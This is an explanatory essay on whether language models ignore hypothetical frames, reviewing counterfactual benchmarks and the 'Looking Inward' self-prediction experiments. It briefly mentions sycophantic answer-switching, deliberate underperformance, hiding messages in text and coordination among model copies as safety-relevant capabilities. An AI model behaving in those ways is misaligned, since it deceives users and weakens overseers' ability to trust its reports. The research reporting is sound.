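# Do language models treat hypothetical and counterfactual questions as direct ones?

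## What it means for a model to ignore a hypothetical

Many questions that people ask language models contain a condition. For example, a recruiter asks how a model would rate an applicant if it did not know her age. A novelist asks how Europe would have developed without the printing press, and a safety researcher asks what the model would do if it found evidence of fraud in a user's email. A good answer to each question depends on the condition, but a model can produce a fluent answer that ignores it. The reader may not notice, because such an answer often looks sensible.

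### Frames and direct questions

A question's *frame* is the wording that makes it conditional, and the *direct question* is what remains without the frame. In "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", the frame is the clause about Paris, and the direct question is which country the Eiffel Tower stands in. The direct answer is France, but the right answer under the frame is Italy.

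Some hypothetical frames are about the model itself, such as "If you were asked this, what would you say?" Researchers can check the reply by asking the same model the question inside the frame directly and recording its output.

Other frames concern what the model knows, such as "what would you decide if you did not know that?" An experiment can supply the right answer here too. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave models yes/no decisions about loans, promotions and the like, once with the person's race and gender in the text and once without. A model's answer to the version without them is what it actually decides when it does not know. Role-play often requires a model to answer as if it did not know something, too. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026),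 a model reads a Spanish sentence and has to reply as a character who understands no Spanish. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) set up a persona's ignorance in two ways: by stating in the prompt that the persona does not know a particular item, or by keeping only the trials in which the persona said it did not recognise the item.

Frames about the world, such as the one about Paris, are harder to mark. Nobody can move Paris and observe the result, so someone has to reason out the right answer, and philosophers have argued for decades about how such reasoning works. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) is Nelson Goodman's match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only if the match was dry, there was oxygen in the room, and other conditions held, with no obvious end to the list. The right answer also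 depends on what the speakers hold fixed. In W. V. Quine's example, Julius Caesar commands in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, and catapults if it is about his choice of weapons.

The Paris question has a mild form of the same weakness. "Italy" is right if the tower stays in Paris and Paris changes country. But someone could hold French history fixed and reason that a French engineer building for a French world's fair would have put his tower in another French city. That person would answer "France" after taking the hypothetical seriously, but a marker with an answer key would score the reply as if they had ignored it. Test items therefore need premises with one obvious reading, and the Paris question comes close enough to be useful.

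The verb forms in a hypothetical are as much a part of its frame as the word "if", because a small change to them can change whether the sentence is true. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false.

### What happens between question and answer

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training on text gradually adjusts. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model has stored in those weights. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to make a general text predictor behave like an assistant,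 and researchers use it to teach a model a particular task.

The Paris question requires both kinds of knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), the source of the question, splits the task into two abilities. A model needs "contextual override" to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France, and "selective retrieval" to keep using the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If it set aside everything it had learned about Paris, it could not infer that the tower would be in Italy.

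How much computation a model can use to combine a hypothetical premise with a stored fact depends on whether it may write before it answers. In a *single forward pass*, the input runs once through the network's layers and yields the next word or piece of a word. If the model must answer at once, it has to combine the premise with the fact in one pass. With *chain of thought*, the model first writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input to later passes.

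Combining facts in a single pass is difficult. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to do it and found that the models needed exponentially more training data as the number of facts in the chain grew. Large commercial models have still improved at it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%. Adding meaningless filler text after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 60%.

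The Eiffel Tower question is easier than Greenblatt's in one respect, because the prompt supplies one of the two steps. But "The Eiffel Tower is in France" is a common enough sentence that a model has very probably memorized it as a single fact, which it can recall without first recalling Paris. A model that tries and fails to combine the two steps can therefore still give the wrong answer "France". So that answer is only weak evidence that the model ignored the words about Italy, since it may have processed them but been unable to use them.

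### Four ways to respond

A model *follows* the frame when it gives the answer the frame calls for. *Collapse* is when a model gives the answer to the direct question even though the frame calls for a different one. Given the trap just described, "collapse" is best used to describe only the output, leaving open what happened inside the model.

*Overcorrection* is reacting to the frame by moving the answer too far or in the wrong direction. For example, a model might rate a loan applicant 7 out of 10 when the file mentions his nationality and 6 when it does not. A researcher shows it the full file and asks what rating it would give if it did not know the nationality. A reply of 6 follows the frame, and a reply of 7 is collapse. Replies of 3 and 9 are both overcorrection, since 3 is too low and 9 moves the rating up instead of down.

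A hypothetical can have a large effect on a real model's answers but move them in the wrong direction. Christian and Mazor told two models to estimate what they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender. Compared with giving no instruction, this moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when race and gender were actually withheld. An experimenter who checked only whether the answers had changed would have counted this as a success.

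*Substitution* is answering a question other than the framed one or the direct one. Suppose a user asks a model how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The reply may instead describe how a good AI system ought to behave. A finding in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) fits this pattern. When models predicted their own behaviour on test items they could see, they did no better than when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

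These failures are easier to tell apart on some questions than on others. Overcorrection is possible only when an answer can go too far in some direction, so it can't occur when the answer is a country. Substitution is the hardest to identify, because the model's answer to a third question may happen to match the framed answer or the direct one. Collapse can be counted if the test items are well chosen.

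### Counting collapse

A second question from Yamin and colleagues keeps Paris in France but supposes that New York is in Canada, and again asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The right answer is France, because moving New York doesn't move the tower. A model will answer "France" if it understood the premise and judged it irrelevant, but also if it skipped the premise altogether, so an observer can't tell from the answer which it did.

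This is a *neutral frame*, one under which the right answer stays the same. The Paris question has an *answer-changing frame*, under which the right answer differs from the direct answer. Only answer-changing frames can reveal collapse. Neutral frames are still necessary, because they catch the opposite mistake, as three crude strategies make plain:

| Strategy | Paris in Italy | New York in Canada | Items it fails |
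|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the frame | France (wrong) | France (right) | answer-changing |
| Repeat the country in the premise | Italy (right) | Canada (wrong) | neutral |
| Apply the premise only where it bears on the question | Italy (right) | France (right) | none |

Yamin and colleagues call the two faults "context-ignoring" and "context-overfitting". Small models that they fine-tuned on such questions learned to repeat the premise, which could be mistaken for skill if the models were tested only on the Paris item.

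Two numbers keep the faults apart. The *collapse rate* is the share of items with an answer-changing frame that get the direct answer:

collapse rate = (answer-changing items that get the direct answer) ÷ (all answer-changing items)

The matching error on neutral frames is the share of neutral items on which the model's answer changes when it should not. Both numbers are meaningful only if the model can answer the direct question. If it does not know where the Eiffel Tower is, we can learn little from its reply about how it treats frames.

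In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 100 answer-changing items. It gets 40 right, gives the direct answer to 35, and responds some other way to the remaining 25. The collapse rate is 35% and the error rate is 60%. It would be wrong to report that the model "ignores hypotheticals 60% of the time", because 25 of the 60 errors are overcorrections, substitutions, refusals or confused answers. The researcher also gives the model 50 neutral items, and its answer shifts on 6 of them, an error rate of 12%. When she rewrites the instructions to stress the premise, the collapse rate falls to 10%, but the error rate on neutral items rises to 44%. The model now relies more on whatever the premise mentions and is worse at distinguishing when the premise matters.

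Longpre and colleagues used an earlier measure similar to the collapse rate. They took questions with a supporting passage and replaced the answer in the passage. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, for example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and sorted the new replies into the original answer, the substitute answer and anything else. Their "memorization ratio" is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers, excluding all other replies. The invented model above would have a memorization ratio of 35 ÷ (35 + 40), or about 47%, compared with a collapse rate of 35%. The difference mattered for the models of 2021 because they often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues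 also had something close to a neutral frame. They replaced "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", another name for the same person, and checked whether the model's answer stayed consistent.

Yes/no questions can also inflate the collapse rate, because every wrong answer is the direct answer. A model that answered at random would have a collapse rate of 50% even if it had no tendency to ignore the hypothetical. Questions with many possible answers avoid this problem.

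Published figures seldom measure collapse in exactly this sense. Joishy, Balappanawar and Bonagiri (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, report that the accuracy of 11 models fell by an average of 14% when the premises of a logic problem contradicted stored knowledge, but a drop in accuracy does not show which wrong answers the models gave. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, and a response can accept the premise at first and abandon it later. Wang and colleagues therefore labelled departures from the premise as "premise drift". Among answers that scored below 60 out of 100, they found it in 14.5% of those from GPT-5.5 and in 38.8% of those from Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share among all answers could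 be much lower.

Whether a frame about the model or its knowledge changes the answer depends on the model. If a model rates the loan applicant 7 whether or not it is told his nationality, then "if you did not know his nationality" is a neutral frame for that model, and a reply of 7 doesn't show whether it ignored the hypothetical. Researchers have to measure both the informed and the uninformed answer to tell which items can show collapse.

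### When the direct answer is the right one

A match between the framed and the direct answer is not always suspicious. The philosopher Gareth Evans, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), considered what people do when asked whether they think there will be a third world war. They think about armies, treaties and governments, just as they would if asked whether there will be a war, rather than searching their minds for a stored opinion. Philosophers call this the transparency view, the view that people find out what they believe by considering the part of the world the belief is about.

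The same holds for "what would you say if you were asked whether there will be a third world war?" A sensible way to find out is to consider the question and see what answer comes. So for a language model, a plain "if you were asked" is close to a neutral frame by construction, and a perfect response would agree with the direct answer. An experimenter can make the frame answer-changing by asking for a property of the reply, such as its third letter. Even then, people can disagree about what the frame contributes. Commenters on the post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* argued about whether a trained model might skip the words "If you got asked this question".

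Evans's method works only when the imagined situation leaves the person with the same evidence they have now. Someone who wonders what they would have said in early 2019 about the chance of a pandemic the following year cannot just consult the facts, because they now know things they didn't know then.

Thinking about a question can help people find out what they believe, but behaviour often has causes that this won't reveal. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people who had picked one product from a row explained their choice by its quality, when its position in the row seemed to have driven the choice. Examining the products more carefully would not have shown them the effect of position.

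## Models trained to predict their own answers

A model is *hypothetically consistent* if its answer to "what would your response to this prompt be?" matches its actual response to the prompt. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models mostly lacked this consistency. When the models had to pick their own continuation of a Wikipedia passage from five options, the three smaller ones did about as well as chance, and the largest, davinci-003, chose correctly only 26% to 31% of the time.

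In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked whether training could make models better at predicting their own answers. They also asked whether a trained model would have *privileged access* to its own behaviour, meaning information about itself that it can use and an equally informed outsider cannot. The paper first appeared in October 2024, and a revised version was published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Its results started the argument over whether models ignore the words "if you were asked".

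### From prompt to score

Binder and colleagues start the test with an ordinary prompt, which they call the object-level prompt. It might ask for the next animal after "fish, dog, panda". They give this prompt to a model and record its answer. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero so that the model gives its most likely answer.

In a separate conversation, they then put a hypothetical question to the same model. It opens with words such as "Suppose you were asked the following", quotes the animal prompt, and asks for the second character of the answer. The model has no record of the first conversation, so it can't look up what it said. Its reply is a *self-prediction*, a statement about what it would itself output for a given prompt. (Many of the actual prompts open with "Previously, you were asked the following question", although in the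 new conversation nobody had asked the model anything.)

If the model answered "lion" in the first conversation, the only correct self-prediction is "i". A reply of "o" scores nothing, and neither does "lion", which is the direct answer and not the character the question asked for. The model's accuracy is the share of such questions it gets right. A single correct reply is weak evidence that the model predicted its answer, because a model that wrongly predicted "tiger" would also have replied "i".

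Binder and colleagues ask for a property of the answer, such as its second character, so that the model has to do something further with its answer. A plain "what would your output be?" is a neutral frame, and a model could get it right by answering the quoted prompt. Chen and colleagues' definition of hypothetical consistency has this weakness because it treats the hypothetical version of a prompt as equivalent to the prompt itself.

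The properties were all simple. For some questions, the model had to give the first, second or third character or word of its answer, or say whether the answer would begin with a vowel. For number sequences, it had to say whether its answer would be even or odd. For multiple-choice questions, it had to say whether it would have picked one of two listed options, or the option that showed a particular attitude, such as seeking wealth.

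The researchers did not allow chain of thought, so the model had to work out both the animal and the second letter of its name before producing any text. If it could have written "lion" first, reading off the second letter would have been trivial.

They compared each score with a baseline that always guesses the model's most common answer for that type of question. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone who always says "even" will be right 80% of the time without looking at the sequence. A score of 80% on that question would therefore be no evidence of knowing how the model responds to particular prompts.

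### Training on the model's own behaviour

To build the training set, the researchers collected a model's real answers and worked out their properties. One prompt asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The model answered "Togo", so the training example asked what the second character of its answer would be and gave "o" as the reply. Fine-tuning used about 30,000 such examples.

The training examples came from six datasets: sentences from Wikipedia to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and two sets of dilemmas about gaining wealth or power. Another six, used only for testing, contained story sentences, animals, English words, exam questions from many subjects, and dilemmas about short-term rewards and self-preservation. The properties were the same in both halves. As Binder and colleagues explain on their conference poster, a model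 might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be asked to predict the second character of its answers on the animal dataset. The test therefore shows whether the skill carries over to new prompts, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of question about them.

On the six new datasets, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, went from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models had done about as well as the baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

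Part of this rise has nothing to do with self-knowledge. Models without the training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Others gave a whole word when the question asked for one character, answering the direct question instead of the hypothetical one. Binder and colleagues marked all such replies as wrong, to avoid rewarding a model that declined the harder questions. After training, the models nearly always gave a usable reply, so they had learned to reply in the form the question asked for, and perhaps also to predict their own answers.

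The gains also varied a great deal with the property. These are GPT-4o's scores on the new datasets:

| What GPT-4o had to predict about its answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% |
| Shows a particular attitude | 78.0% | 86.8% |
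| Is one of two listed options | 77.5% | 92.3% |

The scores in the lower rows look impressive partly because those questions have only two possible replies. GPT-4o's 40.4% on "even or odd" is below chance, probably because of the unusable replies. The second-character question is more informative, since there are many possible letters and the score more than doubled. On the third word, training barely helped, and GPT-4o stayed below the baseline.

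### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

A model could score well on these questions without any special knowledge of itself. If most models continue "fish, dog, panda" similarly, general knowledge of how models answer would be enough. Binder and colleagues therefore added a control, *cross-prediction*, in which one model predicts another's output.

The researchers first trained Llama 70B to predict its own answers. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples, all about Llama's behaviour, and tested how well each model predicted Llama's answers to new prompts. Llama was correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. If self-prediction came only from learning from examples, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, because it was the more capable model.

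The result also held when GPT-4o was the model being predicted. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted them with 36.6%. If one model had been better at the task in general, it would have been more accurate in both comparisons.

Self-prediction training slightly changed Llama's behaviour, so its answers afterwards were not quite the ones it had learned to predict. The researchers trained GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour after this change, which was also the behaviour used in the test. If anything, this gave GPT-4o a small advantage over Llama.

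The researchers tested whether more examples would let GPT-4o predict Llama's behaviour as accurately as Llama does. They trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. That is somewhat higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison but still far below Llama's 48.5%.

The wording of the questions could also have misled GPT-4o, which was asked what "you" would say when the right answers described a different model. When the researchers replaced "you" with "another model" in training it to predict GPT-4, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

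These checks make it hard to attribute the gap to ability, quantity of data or confusing pronouns. But the outsider's training examples gave only properties of Llama's answers, such as the letter "o", and never the full answers, such as "Togo". An outsider trained on thousands of Llama's full answers might have predicted it better. So the experiment shows an advantage only over an outsider with the same training examples.

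Before training, the models showed only faint signs of such an advantage. The self-predictions of GPT-4o and Llama 70B matched their own answers better than they matched other models' answers, but only GPT-4o beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. Newer models seem to have more of this ability without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their next reply and working out which of several paraphrased questions had led to a given response. On average, the models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

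One of the tasks is especially relevant to hypothetical questions because the answer to the hypothetical could differ from the answer to the direct question. Naphade and colleagues gave models an ethical dilemma and let them reason in writing before deciding. They also asked for an immediate decision and, separately, for an immediate prediction of what the model would decide after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate decisions were, which is hard to explain if the model ignored the hypothetical and just answered the dilemma. This doesn't show that the model foresaw its own reasoning, because being asked for a prediction may have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues suggest something similar after examining another model, Qwen3-32B.

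### Predicting probabilities and changed behaviour

Binder and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the trained models had learned more than a list of facts about their own past answers.

The first used the fact that a model often gives different answers to the same prompt when the temperature is above zero. Suppose it names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time, because "cat" and "bat" share it, and "e" 30%. A perfectly calibrated model, asked repeatedly to predict the second character, would answer in the same proportions.

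The researchers measured the gap between predictions and behaviour on 1,000 prompts, sampling each one 20 times. When Llama 70B predicted the second character of its answers to animal sequences, its average error was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after. GPT-4o, cross-trained to predict Llama, had an error of 21.3 points. Llama's self-prediction improved even though its training examples contained only its most likely answer to each prompt, and not how often it gives each answer, such as "bear" 30% of the time.

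GPT-4o showed the same advantage on all four properties the researchers examined. Llama's results were less consistent. On questions about whether its choice would show a particular attitude, Llama's error after self-prediction training was 25.3 points, compared with 19.5 points for a different model trained to predict Llama's behavior.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which were hypothetical questions. GPT-4o's answers to other prompts changed as well. The researchers then asked the hypothetical questions again, using only prompts on which the relevant property of GPT-4o's answer had changed.

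GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour correctly 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been recalling facts about its earlier behaviour, it would have kept predicting its old answers. The difference was largest on questions with only two possible replies, such as those about attitude, where its predictions matched the new behaviour in 76% of cases and the old in 24%. On questions about the second character of its answer, the figures were 33.8% and 23.7%.

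Fine-tuning may narrow the range of a model's answers and so make them easier to guess. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a subset of prompts that corrected for this, the result was almost the same, at 36.3% for the new behaviour and 21.3% for the old. GPT-4 also followed its new behaviour, but the evidence from other models was weaker. Llama 70B followed its new behaviour on average, but on questions about which options it would choose, it matched its old behaviour 69.6% of the time. With more than 1,000 examples of the new behaviour, models began to lose their ability to predict their own behaviour.

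Naphade and colleagues found a similar effect in a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had no training in self-prediction. They fine-tuned it to answer 500 ordinary prompts with words assigned at random from a list of 50. When they then asked it questions that were not in its training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", the model had become more likely to give the assigned word. But the correct reply to such a question is the same word the model was trained to give in answer to the prompt, so it would have done just as well by ignoring the question about itself and answering the prompt.

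### Where self-prediction breaks down

The successes all involve short answers and simple properties. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the main character's name in a 500-word detective story they would write, the length of an explanation they would give, and whether their film review would be positive or negative. Most models failed to beat the most-common-answer baseline on these questions. The researchers left them out of the main comparison because looking for a self-prediction advantage is pointless when a model cannot predict itself at all. The headline averages therefore cover only properties that models had some chance of predicting.

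Even on the simple properties, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 percentage points better than other models did. With this many test questions the difference was statistically significant, but it is too small to matter much. It disappeared on new prompts from the six training datasets, where the other models kept their advantage. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak to carry out the steps that self-prediction requires.

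Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user replies "Are you sure?", and a model that could predict this might warn the user. Most models also failed to beat the baseline on this property, so Binder and colleagues left it out of the main comparison too.

Learning to predict the second characters of its answers also did not make GPT-4o better at foreseeing its own errors and biases. The researchers tested whether the trained model could tell if "Are you sure?" would change its answer, if a user's stated opinion had influenced it, or if its answer to a question would be correct. It did no better than the original GPT-4o or a control model fine-tuned on similar tasks without self-prediction. All scores were between 47% and 55%.

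Self-prediction training did not clearly improve results on most other tests related to self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after the training and the control model scored 0.49. The one clear improvement, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on a task in which the model predicts its own next piece of text, which is close to the task it had trained on. The training did not substantially improve the model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself, hide messages in text or deliberately underperform, all of which would worry safety researchers.

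Blandfort and Pawar found similar limits in 2026 when they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own measured behaviour. Training a model on how often it does something across a group of situations made its statements about such rates more accurate, but did not help it predict its response to a particular prompt. Training on individual prompts improved those specific predictions but not the statements about rates. The models' behaviour also shifted during training, so a model could end up accurately describing how it used to behave.

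### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the trained models predict themselves by *self-simulation*, in which a model internally computes the answer it would give and then works out a property of that answer. In their example, the model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". Some of the network's layers would first compute the likely next word, "Fuji", and later layers would then work out that its second character is "u". The model would output only the "u".

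This would explain why a model predicts its own answers better than an outsider does. When Llama predicts itself, the first step uses the same weights that produce Llama's answers. GPT-4o doesn't have those weights, so it has to estimate the answer from examples. It would also explain why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behaviour, since fine-tuning altered the weights that the first step relies on. The calibration results also fit this explanation, if the model internally represents several likely answers and their probabilities.

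The failures also roughly fit self-simulation. The two steps have to fit into a single forward pass, which normally yields only the next word or part of it. To predict the second word it would write, a model would have to work out the first word and then what would follow it, before writing anything. After training, Llama 70B predicted its first word correctly 67.3% of the time, its second word 12.2% of the time and its third 6.1% of the time. This drop is in the expected direction, though part of it may arise because there are more plausible second words than first words. The models also mostly failed to name the hero of a story they had not yet written, which could require simulating many words.

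Still, self-simulation is a hypothesis about what happens inside the models, and all the evidence for it comes from their outputs. Binder and colleagues call it speculation. They did not look for the two steps in the layers of Llama 70B, though its weights are public.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports only a modest kind of self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model simulating itself has privileged access. But they argue that introspection in a stronger sense also requires the model to represent something about its own internal states, such as that its answer was a guess. Self-simulation does not require this, because the model only has to produce an answer and process it further. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar interpretation of the results, which is that a model can model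 itself better than other models can, but this does not show that it is aware of how it processes information.

Privileged access may not extend to other kinds of question either. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for such access mixed, and contrasts Binder and colleagues' results with Song and colleagues' 2025 study of models' knowledge of language. In that study, a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

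Self-simulation also leaves unclear what the words "Suppose you were asked the following" contribute. A model that had learned to ignore them, answer the quoted prompt internally and report the second letter of its answer would produce the same output as one that treated the question as a hypothetical about itself.

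## Whether that training taught models to skip the words "if you were asked"

Readers raised this possibility in the comments under Binder and colleagues' online announcement of their results. One, writing as Archimedes, thought that putting a question inside a hypothetical was closer to rewording it than to testing self-knowledge, and offered an analogy from statistics. Suppose someone splits a dataset at random and fits a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models may well resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one. A linear model would then be the best predictor of the other linear model without being introspective.

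Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, turned this into a hypothesis about what the fine-tuning does. A trained model might treat the question "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the second letter of your response?" as "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?" If the model would answer "Honduras", it replies "o" either way. Ruthenis was not certain this was happening, but thought it simpler than introspection and typical of the shortcuts that training tends to produce. Ruthenis also asked whether a model using this shortcut would do any worse on the researchers' dataset.

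The training probably didn't teach models to pay attention to the words "if you were asked". Every training question is about a property of the answer that the model gave to the quoted prompt, and the hypothetical frame adds nothing else, so ignoring those words never causes a wrong answer in training. Fine-tuning reinforces whatever produces the right letter, so it can't favour the reasoning that the researchers had in mind over a simpler method that produces the same letter.

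A model that takes the shortcut should also predict its own answers better than other models do. There is no correct next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, so a model's pick depends on its weights. When Llama works out the second letter of "the next country", it will tend to pick the same country as when someone asks it for the country. GPT-4o will tend to pick a different one unless it has learned Llama's habits, which it learns poorly from thousands of examples that each reveal a single letter. Llama would then predict Llama better than GPT-4o does, even if nothing in Llama's processing treated the question as being about Llama.

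Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the model's answer, such as a letter in it, so that a model could not succeed just by answering the quoted prompt. But only the request for the letter changes the right answer, so a model can ignore the words "if you were asked" and still answer correctly.

### How the researchers replied

The first reply was that models do badly before fine-tuning. If the hypothetical were just a rewording, they should have handled it, but GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself than Llama was at predicting GPT-3.5. Ruthenis answered that fine-tuning teaches the shortcut. Without it, models might try to engage with the hypothetical in some complicated way and get confused, and fine-tuning would fix this by teaching them to ignore the hypothetical.

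The behavior of untrained models gives this explanation only mixed support. They refused about half of the hypothetical questions, which looks more like reluctance than confusion. Some may instead skip the words "if you were asked" even without that training. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes how a model asked to predict its response to a message may respond to the message instead.

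The researchers' premise that models predict themselves poorly without training also doesn't hold for some newer models. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the self-prediction training on four newer models, two of which were already well above the most-common-answer baseline before training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 62.2% against a baseline of 38.4%, and Gemma-4-31B scored 52.9% against 38.7%. Llama-3.3-70B was barely above its baseline, and Qwen3-30B was below its baseline. Performance without training therefore depends on the model, so poor performance is at most weak evidence against the shortcut.

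A co-author then argued that the question requires an extra computation. The direct prompt produces "Honduras" and the hypothetical produces "o", so a model that ignored the hypothetical would answer incorrectly. Ruthenis replied that this difference comes from asking for a letter, not from the hypothetical. The model has to take two steps without writing down the first, as it does when it names the 42nd US president's mother without writing "Bill Clinton".

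The co-author agreed that, in this sense, the words "if you were asked" don't matter and that the request for a property matters more, which removed much of the disagreement. The co-author still maintained that the two examples differ. Any capable model can work out who Clinton's mother was, because its training data contain the facts, but GPT-4o could not work out Llama's answers even after training on Llama's behaviour. This difference is real, but it would also appear if the model were using the shortcut.

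Another exchange in the same discussion suggests that the extra step makes the task hard. A commenter found the self-prediction scores surprisingly low, since a model could solve the task by running the query internally. One of the researchers replied that models do much better when they only have to reproduce their answer. GPT-3.5 could reproduce its answers fairly well but struggled to extract a property from them. So it seems to be weak at working on an answer it has not written down, which a model has to do whether or not it skips the words "if you were asked".

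The researchers also pointed to calibration, since the trained models' predictions roughly matched how often they gave even their second and third most likely answers. Archimedes reported changing their opinion a bit because of this, but compared the models to a black box that returns integers. Anyone can find out how often the last digit is 7 by running the box many times, without knowing how it works. Similarly, a model that produces an answer internally and reads off its second letter will give the letters in the right proportions over many trials, without needing any information about those proportions.

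Archimedes suggested a harder test, in which the model names its three most likely answers in one reply, perhaps with a probability for each. Repeating the same shortcut many times would not produce such a list. The researcher who replied liked the idea but doubted it would add much to the existing evidence.

Finally, one of the researchers argued that even the shortcut can teach a model something about itself. People learn about their values from the trolley problem by imagining whether they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Similarly, if a model works out how it would answer a question about introducing subscription fees and then reports that its choice favours wealth, it has stated a fact about itself that is not true of every model. Working out that it would name Paris as the capital of France would not reveal such a fact.

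This seems the best of the four replies because it doesn't depend on showing that the shortcut is false. But it covers only facts that a model can reach by answering a question, and Ruthenis wanted evidence of a more general self-model. For example, a model that dislikes violent films should be able to predict, without writing a review of a slasher film, that the review would be negative. This is similar to the film-review task on which most models could not beat the baseline.

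### Where the predictions differ

The argument in the comments makes the shortcut and self-simulation look more different than they are. The shortcut is a claim about how a model reads the question, and self-simulation is a claim about how it finds the reply, so both can be true. A model that reads the question as "What is the second letter of the next country?" still has to compute "Honduras" internally, using the weights that produce its direct answers. One of the researchers asked whether Archimedes meant self-simulation.

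The two views differ only if self-simulation means working out what the model would say given everything the hypothetical question specifies. The table compares this fuller version of self-simulation with the shortcut.

| Result | If the model skips the frame | If the model simulates the framed situation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models often do badly | Expected, if training teaches the shortcut | Expected, if training brings out the ability |
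| Models predict themselves better than outsiders do | Expected, because the same weights choose the answer | Expected, for the same reason |
| Predictions also match less likely answers | Expected, if the model reads the property off a range of possible answers | Expected, for the same reason |
| Predictions follow changed behaviour | Expected, because the answer to the quoted prompt has changed | Expected, for the same reason |
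| Models fail to predict long responses | Expected, because the answer is too long to compute in one pass | Expected, for the same reason |
| Models have no advantage in predicting their reaction to "Are you sure?" | Expected, because answering the quoted question is not enough | Unexpected, unless the simulation is too difficult |

The views differ only in the last row. In that experiment, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The user then asks it to suppose that they follow up with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and asks whether it is going to change its answer. Unlike "if you were asked", this condition can change the correct reply. A model that skipped it would have no reason to change its answer and would always reply "no".

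After training on this task, Llama 70B predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. So it can't have been skipping the condition and always replying "no", which the training would have penalised. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's reactions 76.5% of the time, so another model could learn whatever Llama had learned just as well, perhaps that Llama tends to back down on hard questions.

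Binder and colleagues tried a second task, in which the hypothetical condition can change the answer. A user mentions that a Stanford professor favours option B, and the model picks B. The user then asks whether the model would have answered differently without that mention. The trained models beat the baseline on this task, but again had no advantage in predicting themselves.

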